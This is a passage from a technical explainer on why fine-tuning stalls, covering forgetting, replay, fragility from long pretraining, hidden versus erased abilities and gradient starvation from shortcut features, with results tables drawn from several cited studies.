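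The harm depends on good pretrained features and a large shift between training and test items. With weaker features, or with test images that closely resembled the training images, ordinary fine-tuning could beat linear probing on the shifted items too. Because fine-tuning improved the in-distribution score, distortion can't explain a plateau on a test set that resembles the training subset. It is a more plausible explanation when the subset is narrow and the test covers the whole task. A model can also lose a core feature as it starts relying on a shortcut, which a later section covers.

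### More examples and fewer correct answers

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can damage knowledge the target task uses comes from factual questions. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five of Meta's open models: LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3 with 8 and 70 billion. The target task was closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from memory, and the questions came from a dataset of Wikipedia facts. The training and main test questions covered ten topics, all about locations, while an out-of-distribution test covered fourteen other topics.

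Before fine-tuning, they measured how often each model could already complete each fact correctly. They turned each fact into incomplete statements using 21 templates and sampled ten completions for each statement. They then sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions: zero, up to a quarter, up to half, up to three quarters, and more than three quarters. They trained separate models on facts from each level, with training sets ranging from 60 examples to the whole group.

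Scores rose between 60 and 240 examples and then generally fell, and training on a whole group gave close to the worst result. Ye and colleagues report a drop of up to 14% between 240 and 1,920 examples, but that figure (13.69 points) comes from comparing a LLaMA-3-8B model trained on 1,920 unknown facts with one trained on 240 half-known facts. When both models trained on unknown facts, the drop was still large, at 8.86 points. The location of the peak also varies with the base model and the training settings, as Ye and colleagues note in an appendix.

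The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's main test scores from the part of the study that also restored parameters. These scores differ slightly from the averages over repeated runs. The last two columns show the results after Ye and colleagues trained the model on 1,920 examples and then reset some of its parameters to their original values.

| Facts used for training (share of completions correct) | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920, 20% restored | 1,920, 40% restored |
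|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.33 | 44.96 | 54.81 | 55.44 |
| Up to a quarter | 57.96 | 52.43 | 58.33 | 22.06 |
| A quarter to a half | 59.32 | 58.80 | 62.21 | 59.97 |
| Half to three quarters | 59.12 | 57.70 | 58.93 | 6.92 |
| Above three quarters | 53.97 | 55.22 | 58.66 | 56.50 |

The large falls are in the first two rows, where the model was learning facts it did not know or barely knew. The changes in the other three rows, including a small rise in the last, are comparable to the variation between repeated runs. So there is much stronger evidence that training on unfamiliar facts does harm than that any training beyond 240 examples does.

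The test questions cover different facts from the training questions, so almost every correct answer has to come from what the model already knew. In the 8-billion-parameter case, even the models trained on unknown facts correctly answered fewer than 2% of the unknown test questions. Once a model has learned the question format, further examples can barely raise its score on this test, but they can still lower it.

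Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on well-known ones. After training on 1,920 unknown facts, LLaMA-3-8B answered 83.5% of the best-known test questions correctly, compared with 93.2% after training on 1,920 well-known facts. On questions about facts in the middle level, it scored 55.0%, compared with 75.6% after training on facts from that level. The 70-billion-parameter model also did worse after training on unknown facts, scoring 72.1% on the best-known questions, compared with 89.8% after training on well-known facts. On the fourteen untrained topics, LLaMA-3-8B scored 46.2 after training on unknown facts and 53.7 after training on half-known ones.

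### Data, updates and the scoring rule

Ye and colleagues trained every model for one epoch with batches of eight and the same peak learning rate, so 240 examples gave 30 updates and 1,920 gave 240. We therefore don't know whether the extra examples or the extra updates caused the fall. They could have separated the two by training on 240 examples for eight epochs, which also gives 240 updates, or on 1,920 examples in batches of 64, which gives 30.

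However, the number of updates can't fully explain the scores. All five models in the 1,920 column took 240 steps, but their scores ranged from 45 to 59, so the content of the examples also matters. Those steps may have changed some models more than others, because unknown facts keep producing large errors and the setup didn't hold the distance from the original parameters constant.

The scoring rule is another possible problem. Ye and colleagues average the accuracy on the five mastery levels, giving each a weight of 20%. For LLaMA-3-8B, the best-known facts are only 9.6% of the test questions and the two least-known levels are 63%, so the average gives well-known facts about twice their actual share. That makes it sensitive to forgetting. Counting every question equally changes the scores after 1,920 examples a good deal:

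| Facts used for training | Levels weighted equally | Questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 31.4 |
| Up to a quarter | 52.7 | 42.2 |
| A quarter to a half | 57.5 | 44.4 |
| Half to three quarters | 55.2 | 40.3 |
| Above three quarters | 53.9 | 38.7 |

Unknown facts are still the worst to train on and half-known facts the best, and the gap between them grows slightly, from 12 points to 13. The weighting also moves barely known facts from fourth place to second. Doing the same check on the fall between 240 and 1,920 examples would require the accuracy for each level at 240 examples, which the main tables don't give.

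### Undoing part of the training

To find out why scores fell, Ye and colleagues first measured how far the fine-tuned models had moved from the base model in their predictions. They used LLaMA-3-8B and the best-known test facts. For the first word or word-piece of each answer, they took the ten candidates that the fine-tuned model rated highest and rescaled both models' probabilities so that these ten summed to one. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

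KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

where p comes from the fine-tuned model and p′ from the base model. It is zero when the two agree. If the base model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two candidates and the fine-tuned model splits it evenly, the divergence is 0.51.

The fine-tuned models' divergence from the base model fell between 60 and 240 training examples and then rose, most of all for models trained on unknown or barely known facts. Accuracy on the best-known facts fell as the divergence rose. This correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because some of it would appear whatever had caused the errors. The base model usually gets these facts right, so a fine-tuned model that gets them wrong must have moved away from it.

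The restoration test is more informative because it changes the model directly. Ye and colleagues ranked the parameters by relative change, |new − old| / |old|, and reset the most changed ones to their old values without further training. For the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, restoring 40% of the parameters raised the score from 44.96 to 55.44. The knowledge was evidently still recoverable, and some of the updates had been keeping the model from using it.

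But restoring 40% lowered two of the five models' scores to 22 and 7, and restoring 60% brought all five below 2. The results from restoring less are more convincing. Restoring 10% improved all five models on both the main test and the untrained topics. Restoring 20% improved all five on the main test but made one worse on the untrained topics.

Restoration also revealed a small trade-off between new and old knowledge. The model trained on 1,920 unknown facts answered only 16.6% of its own training questions correctly. Restoring 20% of its parameters lowered that to 15.2%, a loss of about 27 newly learned facts. But the model recovered many more answers to other questions, and its main test score rose by almost ten points.

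Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates were unnecessary, but that figure depends on measuring relative change. A parameter that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, while one that moves from 0.1 to 0.11 has changed by only 10%, although it moved ten times as far. A few parameters near zero can therefore account for most of the total relative change. The test shows that undoing many updates helps, but not that 90% of the movement was useless.

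Training on unknown facts could have interfered with stored facts, or it could have taught the model to give a plausible guess instead of retrieving an answer it had stored. Restoring the parameters would help in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. Either way, more training made the model worse at the target task by damaging an ability it already had.

The problem may be milder for ordinary datasets, which mix facts of all levels. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on a random mixture gave a best score of 58.67, close to the best scores in the table without restoration. Restoration also helped less on other tasks. Restoring 10% of the parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 59.6% and made almost no difference to summarising news articles.

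### Replay and the target task

If fine-tuning hurts the target task by damaging older abilities, then replay, which mixes some of the old data into training, should help. Practitioners mostly use replay to protect old tasks, but Kotha and Liang, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve the new task, even though some of the training steps go to other data.

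Their main experiments trained models with 150 million parameters on a total of 4 billion tokens, nearly all general web text. Each target task had only 4 million tokens. The standard procedure was to train on all the web text and then on the target data, with a tuned learning rate and number of repetitions. In the replay runs, they moved some of the web text into the second stage and shortened the first, so the total number of steps stayed the same.

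They expressed the gain in held-out target loss as data efficiency. A data efficiency of 2 means that the standard procedure would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss, according to a power law fitted to separate runs. The best amount of replay gave 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for computer code. For instruction following, training on 4 million target tokens with replay therefore reached the same loss as training on about 7.5 million without it. If replay helps by preventing forgetting, it should help less on tasks that draw less on the old data. The web text excluded code, so the results are in roughly the expected order, but three tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

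The benefit of replay also depended on how much of the target data the model had already seen. In a related experiment with code, replay was important when all the target data came at the end of training. When three quarters of it had appeared during pretraining, replay no longer helped and was sometimes slightly harmful.

Kotha and Liang then tried replay on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. On web navigation, fine-tuning on human demonstrations alone gave an accuracy of 32.86%, and mixing in general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%, depending on the replay setting. General instructions worked better than demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset, so the gain did not come simply from more practice at similar tasks. They also trained a model on 200 million tokens of Basque, where adding general web text improved accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to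 2%, again depending on the setting. Because the amount of target data stayed fixed, replay also added training steps. If half the data is replay, training takes twice as long, and some of the gain may come from the longer run.

Protection against forgetting could explain why replay improved performance on the target task. The interference formula shows how this might work. In the earlier example, with g·g_new = −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step on target data alone raised the old loss by 0.05. If a quarter of each step follows the old gradient instead, and g·g = 1, the old loss rises by only 0.1 × (0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25) = 0.0125. Kotha and Liang also found that replay reduced forgetting of general web text.

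But they offer two other explanations. One is instability at the start of fine-tuning, when the training loss jumps sharply for the first few steps before it comes down. Replay could reduce the jump by making the change of data less abrupt, and it gives the model more steps to recover. They call this hypothesis "relatively vague" and say it needs more experiments.

Their other explanation is that a model overfits when it has few target examples, which they illustrate with linear regression in 400 dimensions. The pretrained solution is close to the target solution, and fine-tuning estimates a correction from a small number of noisy points. With fewer points than dimensions, the correction fits the noise, and the model can do worse than random guessing. Replayed points help because the pretrained solution fits them well, so they discourage large corrections. Penalising large corrections directly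 works even better in this toy model.

Kotha and Liang tried weight decay as the equivalent penalty in the language models, but it helped little, gaining less than 2% on web navigation. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, while the penalty in the toy model pulls them towards the pretrained solution, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the toy model is right. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters would be a closer test.

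Overfitting and forgetting are hard to separate here because noise in a few examples can push a model away from a good solution it already had. But a model can also overfit without losing any earlier ability, and an unstable start to training can waste steps without doing lasting damage. The replay results show that training on target data alone was not the best way to learn the target task, but they don't show that forgetting was the reason.

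### Why longer pretraining can make models fragile

The damage from an update of a given size also depends on the model. As the previous section described, OLMo-1B performed worse after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained for longer, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. The two versions they compared came from a single training run in which the learning rate was still falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data.

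To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, reducing the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured perplexity on web text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Eventually this extra sensitivity outweighed the benefit of longer training, and models trained for longer had higher perplexity after the noise was added. With more noise, this happened after less training.

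Random noise is a useful test because it is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so the slope term averages to zero and only the curvature term remains. In the two-parameter example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 0.01 × (50 + 0.5), or about 0.25, on average. If longer pretraining lowered the loss by 0.1 but doubled both curvatures, the same noise would raise the loss by about 0.50, and the longer-trained model would end up with a loss about 0.15 higher than the other model's.

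A simple linear network shows why sensitivity might grow. Such a network learns the features of its data one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ², but it also gives the noise a new way to do harm, in proportion to σ. In the analysis by Springer and colleagues, the loss after noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. If 2dγ² = 0.5, a feature of strength 1 can lower the loss by up to 0.5, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Late in pretraining only weak features are left to learn, and these cost more in fragility than they contribute.

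Fine-tuning produced a pattern similar to that of random noise. At a fixed learning rate, the longer a small model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning worsened its perplexity on web text. At high enough learning rates, performance on the target task also got worse beyond a certain amount of pretraining. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each model, the decline disappeared on most of the target tasks, but the longest-trained models still did worse on two of the six, both text classification. A lower learning rate protects a sensitive model by keeping the changes to its weights small, but this can also stop it from learning enough.

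It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B over the same range of pretraining, and the controlled experiments used far smaller models. In Springer and colleagues' explanation, the point at which more pretraining starts to lower performance after fine-tuning depends on the size of the update, the model and the task, so there need not be a fixed limit on pretraining.

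How much a model forgets also depends on when it first saw the data. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: general pretraining, training on a specialised subject such as music, and fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry. Some models also saw part of the music data during pretraining. In the smaller models, this early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music after the second stage, but it helped them retain more of the subject after learning chemistry. With the total amount of music data fixed, using all of it in the second stage gave the best result immediately after that stage, while moving some of it into pretraining gave the best retention after fine-tuning. The study measured retention of an earlier subject, so the effect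 would help on a new task only if that task relied on the subject. Still, two base models that score the same on an ability before fine-tuning may retain very different amounts of it afterwards.

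## When forgetting accompanies a plateau without causing it

A fine-tuned model can stop improving and also do worse on older tests even if forgetting didn't cause the plateau. The target task may not use the ability the model lost, as when a model that answers medical questions in English forgets French. Or the model may still have the ability but no longer show it, perhaps because fine-tuning changed how it writes its answers. This can still lower the target score, but the ability may be much easier to recover than one that training has erased.

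### Similar gains with very different forgetting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that changing the training settings can remove most of the forgetting while barely affecting the new task. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 examples of tool use, in which the model must pick the right software tool and fill in its inputs. The table gives percentage scores averaged over three runs of two epochs each. The gentle setting used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, and the aggressive one used 0.00005 and batches of 64.

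| Model | Tool use | Average of six older tests | Following instructions | Writing code | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 71.76 |
| Gentle setting | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 71.57 |
| Aggressive setting | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 70.48 |

The gentle setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on the older tests. The tool-use test has 97 items, so 1.03 points is one item, and the two settings were effectively tied on tool use.

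If the aggressive model had stalled at 67% because it had become bad at following instructions, the gentle model should have scored higher, since it kept nearly all of that ability, but it didn't. This is evidence against forgetting as the cause but does not rule it out, because a lower learning rate can also make a model learn less from the new examples. For example, the gentle model could have lost three points that way and gained two by forgetting less.

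The pattern also varied with the task. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the aggressive setting gained 9.3 points on MMLU but lost 33 on the other tests, while a gentler one gained 12.1 and lost nothing. Forgetting may have held back the aggressive run. But a learning rate too high for the task would harm both new learning and old abilities, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

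Questions from the American bar exam went the other way. Qwen2.5-7B gained 23.3 points on them at a cost of 9.9 points on the older tests, and when the researchers limited that cost to two points, the best gain was only 7.3. Here forgetting looks like a side effect of the larger updates that the task needed, and a strict rule against forgetting would have made the model plateau lower. (Many of the test questions reword training questions, so some of the gain is recall.)

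None of this applies when the target task tests the ability that the model is losing. For the closed-book questions and MATH problems in the previous section, the lost answers were part of the target score. The comparison also covers only the abilities that the older tests measure, and a model could lose another ability that the target task needs.

Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the parameters moved and how the loss on the new task changed during training, but neither measure clearly distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that did not. Detecting forgetting therefore requires testing the older abilities directly.

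### Removing the forgetting without changing the score

If forgetting holds back the target task, a method that prevents it should raise the target score. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, offer such a method, called FINCH, which lowers the learning rate when the loss on the current batch is high. It rests on an upper limit for the amount that one step of plain gradient descent can add to the loss on old tasks:

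increase in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small steps the first term dominates.

The bound can be derived in three steps if the parameters and the network's derivatives stay within fixed limits. First, a small change in the parameters alters the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the length of the change, plus a curvature term. Second, in plain gradient descent, that length is η times the size of the gradient. Third, the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(2L).

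FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting η = κ/√L, where κ is a number chosen in advance. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

Prashant and colleagues tested it on two models and three tasks: facts about invented authors, chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. The table gives the results for the invented authors. The older tests cover common sense, general knowledge and following instructions, and their figures are average changes in percentage points.

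| Training | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, older tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH's reported 93% cut in forgetting comes from adding up the average changes on the older tests across all six combinations of model and task. The total is a loss of 61.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 for FINCH. In this sum, a gain in one combination can offset a loss in another.

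On the invented authors, FINCH removed most of the measured forgetting but left the target score about the same. With 400 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between FINCH and ordinary training are well within the noise. The loss of general ability therefore probably didn't keep ordinary fine-tuning at 83%. We would also least expect forgetting to matter on a task like this, because pretraining couldn't have supplied facts about people who don't exist.

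Lowering the learning rate alone reduced scores on the new facts by 14 to 18 points, which seems to conflict with the tool-use result. Part of the conflict comes from how Prashant and colleagues chose the learning rates. They picked the ordinary rate for the best target score and the low rate to keep forgetting under two points, and a rate in between might have given a better compromise. But the bar-exam result is consistent with theirs, so some tasks do seem to need large updates.

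The theory behind FINCH is less convincing than its results. The bound limits the possible damage, but the actual damage may be much smaller. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so a batch with a large gradient does not necessarily cause a proportionally large step. In one control, lowering the cap on gradient size from 1 to 0.01 reduced Qwen3-4B's drop on the older tests only from 9.6 points to 8.3. If large gradients had been the main problem, the lower cap should have helped more. FINCH may work mainly because it keeps the early steps small.

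### Why large and small steps end in different models

Two models with the same fine-tuning loss can differ in how much their representations have changed. Rofin and colleagues, who found that higher learning rates caused more forgetting at equal loss, also measured this change. They took the directions in which a model's activations vary most and calculated the average angle between those directions before and after fine-tuning. The angle is zero if the two sets of directions span the same space. At any given fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles, and much of the difference arose early in training.

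To see why, they took individual updates from the first 100 steps and measured the loss and the angle at points along each one. As the update got longer, the loss fell by less and less, while the angle grew roughly in proportion to the length. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.04 and rotates the representation by 0.01 radians, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.06 and rotates the representation by 0.02 radians. Lowering the loss by 0.12 then takes three short steps or two long ones. If the rotations add up, the short steps rotate the representation by 0.03 radians in total and the long ones by 0.04. The two models fit the new data equally well, but the one trained with long steps is further from where it started.

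Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a very simple network that gives each input feature its own weight. Pretraining and fine-tuning used different but overlapping sets of features. Training with either large or small steps fitted the fine-tuning data, but large steps removed much of the weight on the features used only in pretraining. The correct solution to the new task gives those features no weight, so forgetting brought this model closer to it. A real model may also have to give up old habits to learn a new task, such as writing long explanations when the task requires one word, and this would count as forgetting on a test of the old habit.

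They use the same reasoning to explain why longer pretraining can make models fragile. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. An update of a given size then does more damage. If they are right, the learning-rate schedule causes at least part of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in models trained for longer.

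### When failed training comes first

Researchers had a similar argument about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. When they fine-tuned its large version repeatedly on the same small dataset, changing only the random seed, one run could produce a good model and the next a useless one. Some blamed catastrophic forgetting, and others blamed the small size of the datasets. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) argued that both explanations were wrong.

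They examined three failed and three successful runs on RTE, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. To locate the forgetting, they replaced the top layers of each fine-tuned network with the original ones, a few at a time, and measured how well it predicted missing words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at this, but restoring around 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The successful models had also forgotten some of it in their top layers, but far less.

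However, the failed models had never learned the new task. Their training loss stayed close to 0.69, the loss from guessing evenly between two answers. The gradients reaching the lower layers were tiny, so those layers hardly learned. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that failed optimisation caused the forgetting. They measured forgetting only at the end of training, so they had to infer the order of events, but a model that can't fit its own training examples clearly has a problem other than lost general knowledge.

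Their remedies support this reading. The first restored a correction in the Adam optimiser that the standard BERT recipe had left out. With the usual settings, this correction multiplies the first step by about 0.32 and the tenth by about 0.15, and its effect fades over the next few thousand steps. The second was to train for longer at a lower learning rate. Both made failures much rarer, but smaller early steps would also reduce forgetting, so the remedies alone can't show which problem came first.

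The size of the dataset mattered mostly because it set the number of steps. Training on 1,000 examples for three epochs caused many more failures than training on the full datasets. When the researchers kept the 1,000 examples but trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, the failures almost disappeared. Accuracy was still lower, because the models had fewer examples to learn from.

### Abilities that are hidden rather than erased

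Results from Joshi and colleagues give a first hint that some abilities that seem lost may only be hidden. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, such as code or a worked solution, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A model that could still identify the right answers but had trouble writing them would produce this pattern. The two groups of tests also cover different abilities, though, so testing the same ability in both formats would be a better check.

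In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues examined the internals of small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they pretrained models to count the letter *a* in strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter *b* in strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The models could get every fine-tuning example right by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning, some models did badly when asked to count *a*, as if they had forgotten how.

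But in most cases a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could still recover the number of *a*s about as well as it could before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model count *a* again, though it became worse at counting *b*. Jain and colleagues describe the change as a "wrapper", a small adjustment on top of an ability that is still intact. At the larger of their two learning rates, the probe sometimes did worse, so fine-tuning can also damage the ability itself.

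A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model can use it to answer. Part of the probe's success may come from its own training on labelled examples. The effect of deleting neurons is harder to explain as new learning because deletion adds nothing to the network, although the researchers used data from the old task to choose which neurons to delete.

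The researchers also trained the model briefly on the old task to see how quickly it recovered. If fine-tuning has only hidden an ability, a few steps should be enough to restore it. But a model may also learn a simple task quickly from scratch, so they compared the recovery with a model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining but never *a*. That model needed about 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly, and managed it only at the larger learning rate. Models that had once counted *a* needed between 100 and 1,000 steps if they had also had plenty of practice with *b* in pretraining, and about 3,000 if they had not. The faster recovery is good evidence that the ability survived, but the slower one is much weaker evidence because it took only a third fewer steps than the comparison model needed.

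They repeated the test with models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. After fine-tuning, one of these models included a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model's share was 56% and the control's was 31%. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%. Because the control also improved quickly, only the difference between the two models is evidence that something survived fine-tuning. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small number of stories, but all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 steps.

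Even in a fair comparison, a model might relearn twists quickly because it retains what it learned about surprise and story structure, not because its old ability to write twists is intact. The distinction may not matter much to someone trying to get past a plateau, since a little training on the right examples would help either way.

### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on a narrow subset of the data can hide a model's abilities in a simple way. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with image classifiers that already recognised all the classes in a dataset. They fine-tuned the classifiers on images in a new style, such as sketches, from only about half the classes, then tested them on all the classes in that style. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all classes and for the absent classes, which were left out of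 fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet drawings, all | ImageNet drawings, absent | VTAB, all | VTAB, absent | Office-Home, all | Office-Home, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.6 | 23.8 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.3 | 3.5 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned, with offset | 57.1 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |

Accuracy fell on the absent classes because the models almost always chose one of the classes they were fine-tuned on. The fall looks like severe forgetting, but when Mai and colleagues allowed the models to choose only among the absent classes, accuracy rose during the first few epochs and then stayed stable. The models could still tell those classes apart, and had even got better at it in the new style.

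The loss function creates this bias because an absent class is never the right answer during fine-tuning, so every example pushes its score down. The remedy is to add the same number, γ, to the scores of all the absent classes. If the model gives an image of an absent class a score of 6 for the right answer, 4 for another absent class and 8 for a fine-tuned class, it gets the image wrong. With γ = 3, the absent classes score 9 and 7, so the model gets it right. But the same offset would make the model misclassify an image of a fine-tuned class that had scored 8 for the right answer and 6 for an absent class.

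The last row of the table uses a method that chooses γ from the fine-tuning data alone, by treating some practised classes as absent. It raised overall accuracy by about 14 points on the ImageNet drawings and 19 on Office-Home. On VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks, the method chose too large an offset, and overall accuracy fell. A more cautious method of choosing γ raised overall accuracy on all three datasets.

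Adding the same number to every absent class's score can't teach a model to distinguish a violin from a guitar, so accuracy recovered this way is stronger evidence of a hidden ability than quick relearning. But this method only detects abilities hidden by a uniform bias against the absent classes. Mai and colleagues also found that the result was robust with plain gradient descent, but with Adam it required a small enough learning rate and weight decay.

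On Office-Home, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the whole task from 63.8% to 53.5%, even though the models could still tell the absent classes apart.

### When repair afterwards fails

Language models have a similar bias against tokens that are missing from the fine-tuning data, but it is much harder to undo. The last layer holds a list of numbers for each token, called its output embedding, which the model uses to calculate that token's score. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several open models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much worse they became at predicting English text and code. Many English tokens rarely or never appear in the Korean text, so training keeps pushing their scores down.

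Each of these pushes is tiny, but they nearly all go the same way, and Adam turns them into large steps. Its update is roughly

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is the recent average gradient, √v is its recent typical size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, m and √v are about equal, and the step is close to η however small the gradient is. With a gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 91% of its full size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts it to 0.1%.

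Han and colleagues tested the explanation by freezing groups of parameters during training. Freezing the parts of the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of their six settings. This freezing did not reduce what the models learned about Korean and improved it by at most about 5%, so most of this forgetting was not limiting learning on the new task either. Raising ε for the output layer alone prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings. When they fine-tuned models on English instructions instead, freezing the output embeddings made little difference, so the explanation applies mainly when the new data leaves out much of the old vocabulary.

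They then tried to repair the damage after training. Because the embeddings of the missing tokens had largely drifted in the same direction, they subtracted different fractions of that shared drift. At best, this reversed only 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Subtracting all of the drift also undid between 8% and 134% of what the models had learned about Korean, where more than 100% means the model ended up worse at Korean than before training.

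The repair fails because the damage does not come from the shared drift. When the researchers removed only that drift, forgetting stayed about the same. When they instead removed the rest of the change in the embeddings, forgetting grew to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its previous level. They infer that the other changes partly compensated for the drift and preserved some of the old abilities, so subtracting the drift leaves those changes with nothing to correct.

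Resetting parameters after a much shorter training run did restore accuracy in the previous section's factual question-answering models, so repair can sometimes work. A failed repair also doesn't prove that the old ability is gone. The models may still retain most of what they learned about English in a form that simple edits to the embeddings can't recover. A better test would be to retrain them briefly on English alongside a comparison model that had never learned it.

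## How shortcuts stop a model from learning more

Forgetting, whether real or apparent, concerns abilities the model had before fine-tuning. A shortcut can cause a plateau even if the model loses none of them, because examples the shortcut already solves contribute almost no gradient for learning anything else. The model may therefore fail to learn the core feature even when every example contains it.

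### Gradient starvation

Consider a task with two labels, +1 and −1, and a model that outputs a single number f(x), whose sign is its answer. An example's margin is m = y·f(x), where y is the correct label. A positive margin means that the answer is right, and a large one means that the model is confident. The cross-entropy loss and the size of its slope are

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

push = σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

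An example's push on the margin is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, so easy examples have small pushes. The gradient for any weight is the sum, over all examples, of each example's push times the weight's effect on that example's margin. The model therefore learns almost nothing about any feature from an example with a tiny push.

Suppose a model is learning to find fractures in X-ray scans, and every training scan with a fracture also has a technician's mark in the corner. At the start, all margins are zero and each scan's gradient is scaled by 0.5. Once the model has learned to detect the mark and the margins reach 5, the scaling factor falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The fracture line still predicts the label perfectly, but the gradient for learning it is almost gone. Further training widens the margins and shrinks the gradient further.

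Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They described it for features that differ in frequency, where the most common ones block the learning of rarer ones that are just as informative. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition for extremely wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters. The analysis splits what such a network learns into separate features. Each has a strength s in the training data, and z* is the fully trained model's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

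dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

which means that making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained model with a weaker response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens in a task with two labels and two slightly overlapping features, when feature 1 is the stronger.

It also shows the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two curved bands of points. When no straight line could separate the bands, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the bands, the horizontal coordinate alone was almost enough to separate them, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not bring the curved boundary back. Ignoring weaker features can still be useful, because it can prevent overfitting if the test data share the dominant feature.

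### Shortcuts with counterexamples

Few shortcuts hold without exception. Suppose the mark gives the right answer on 90% of the scans, and the other 10% are counterexamples, on which it gives the wrong one. A model that uses only the mark has a margin of a on the first group and −a on the second. It settles where the two groups push equally hard:

0.9 · σ(−a) = 0.1 · σ(a), so a = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

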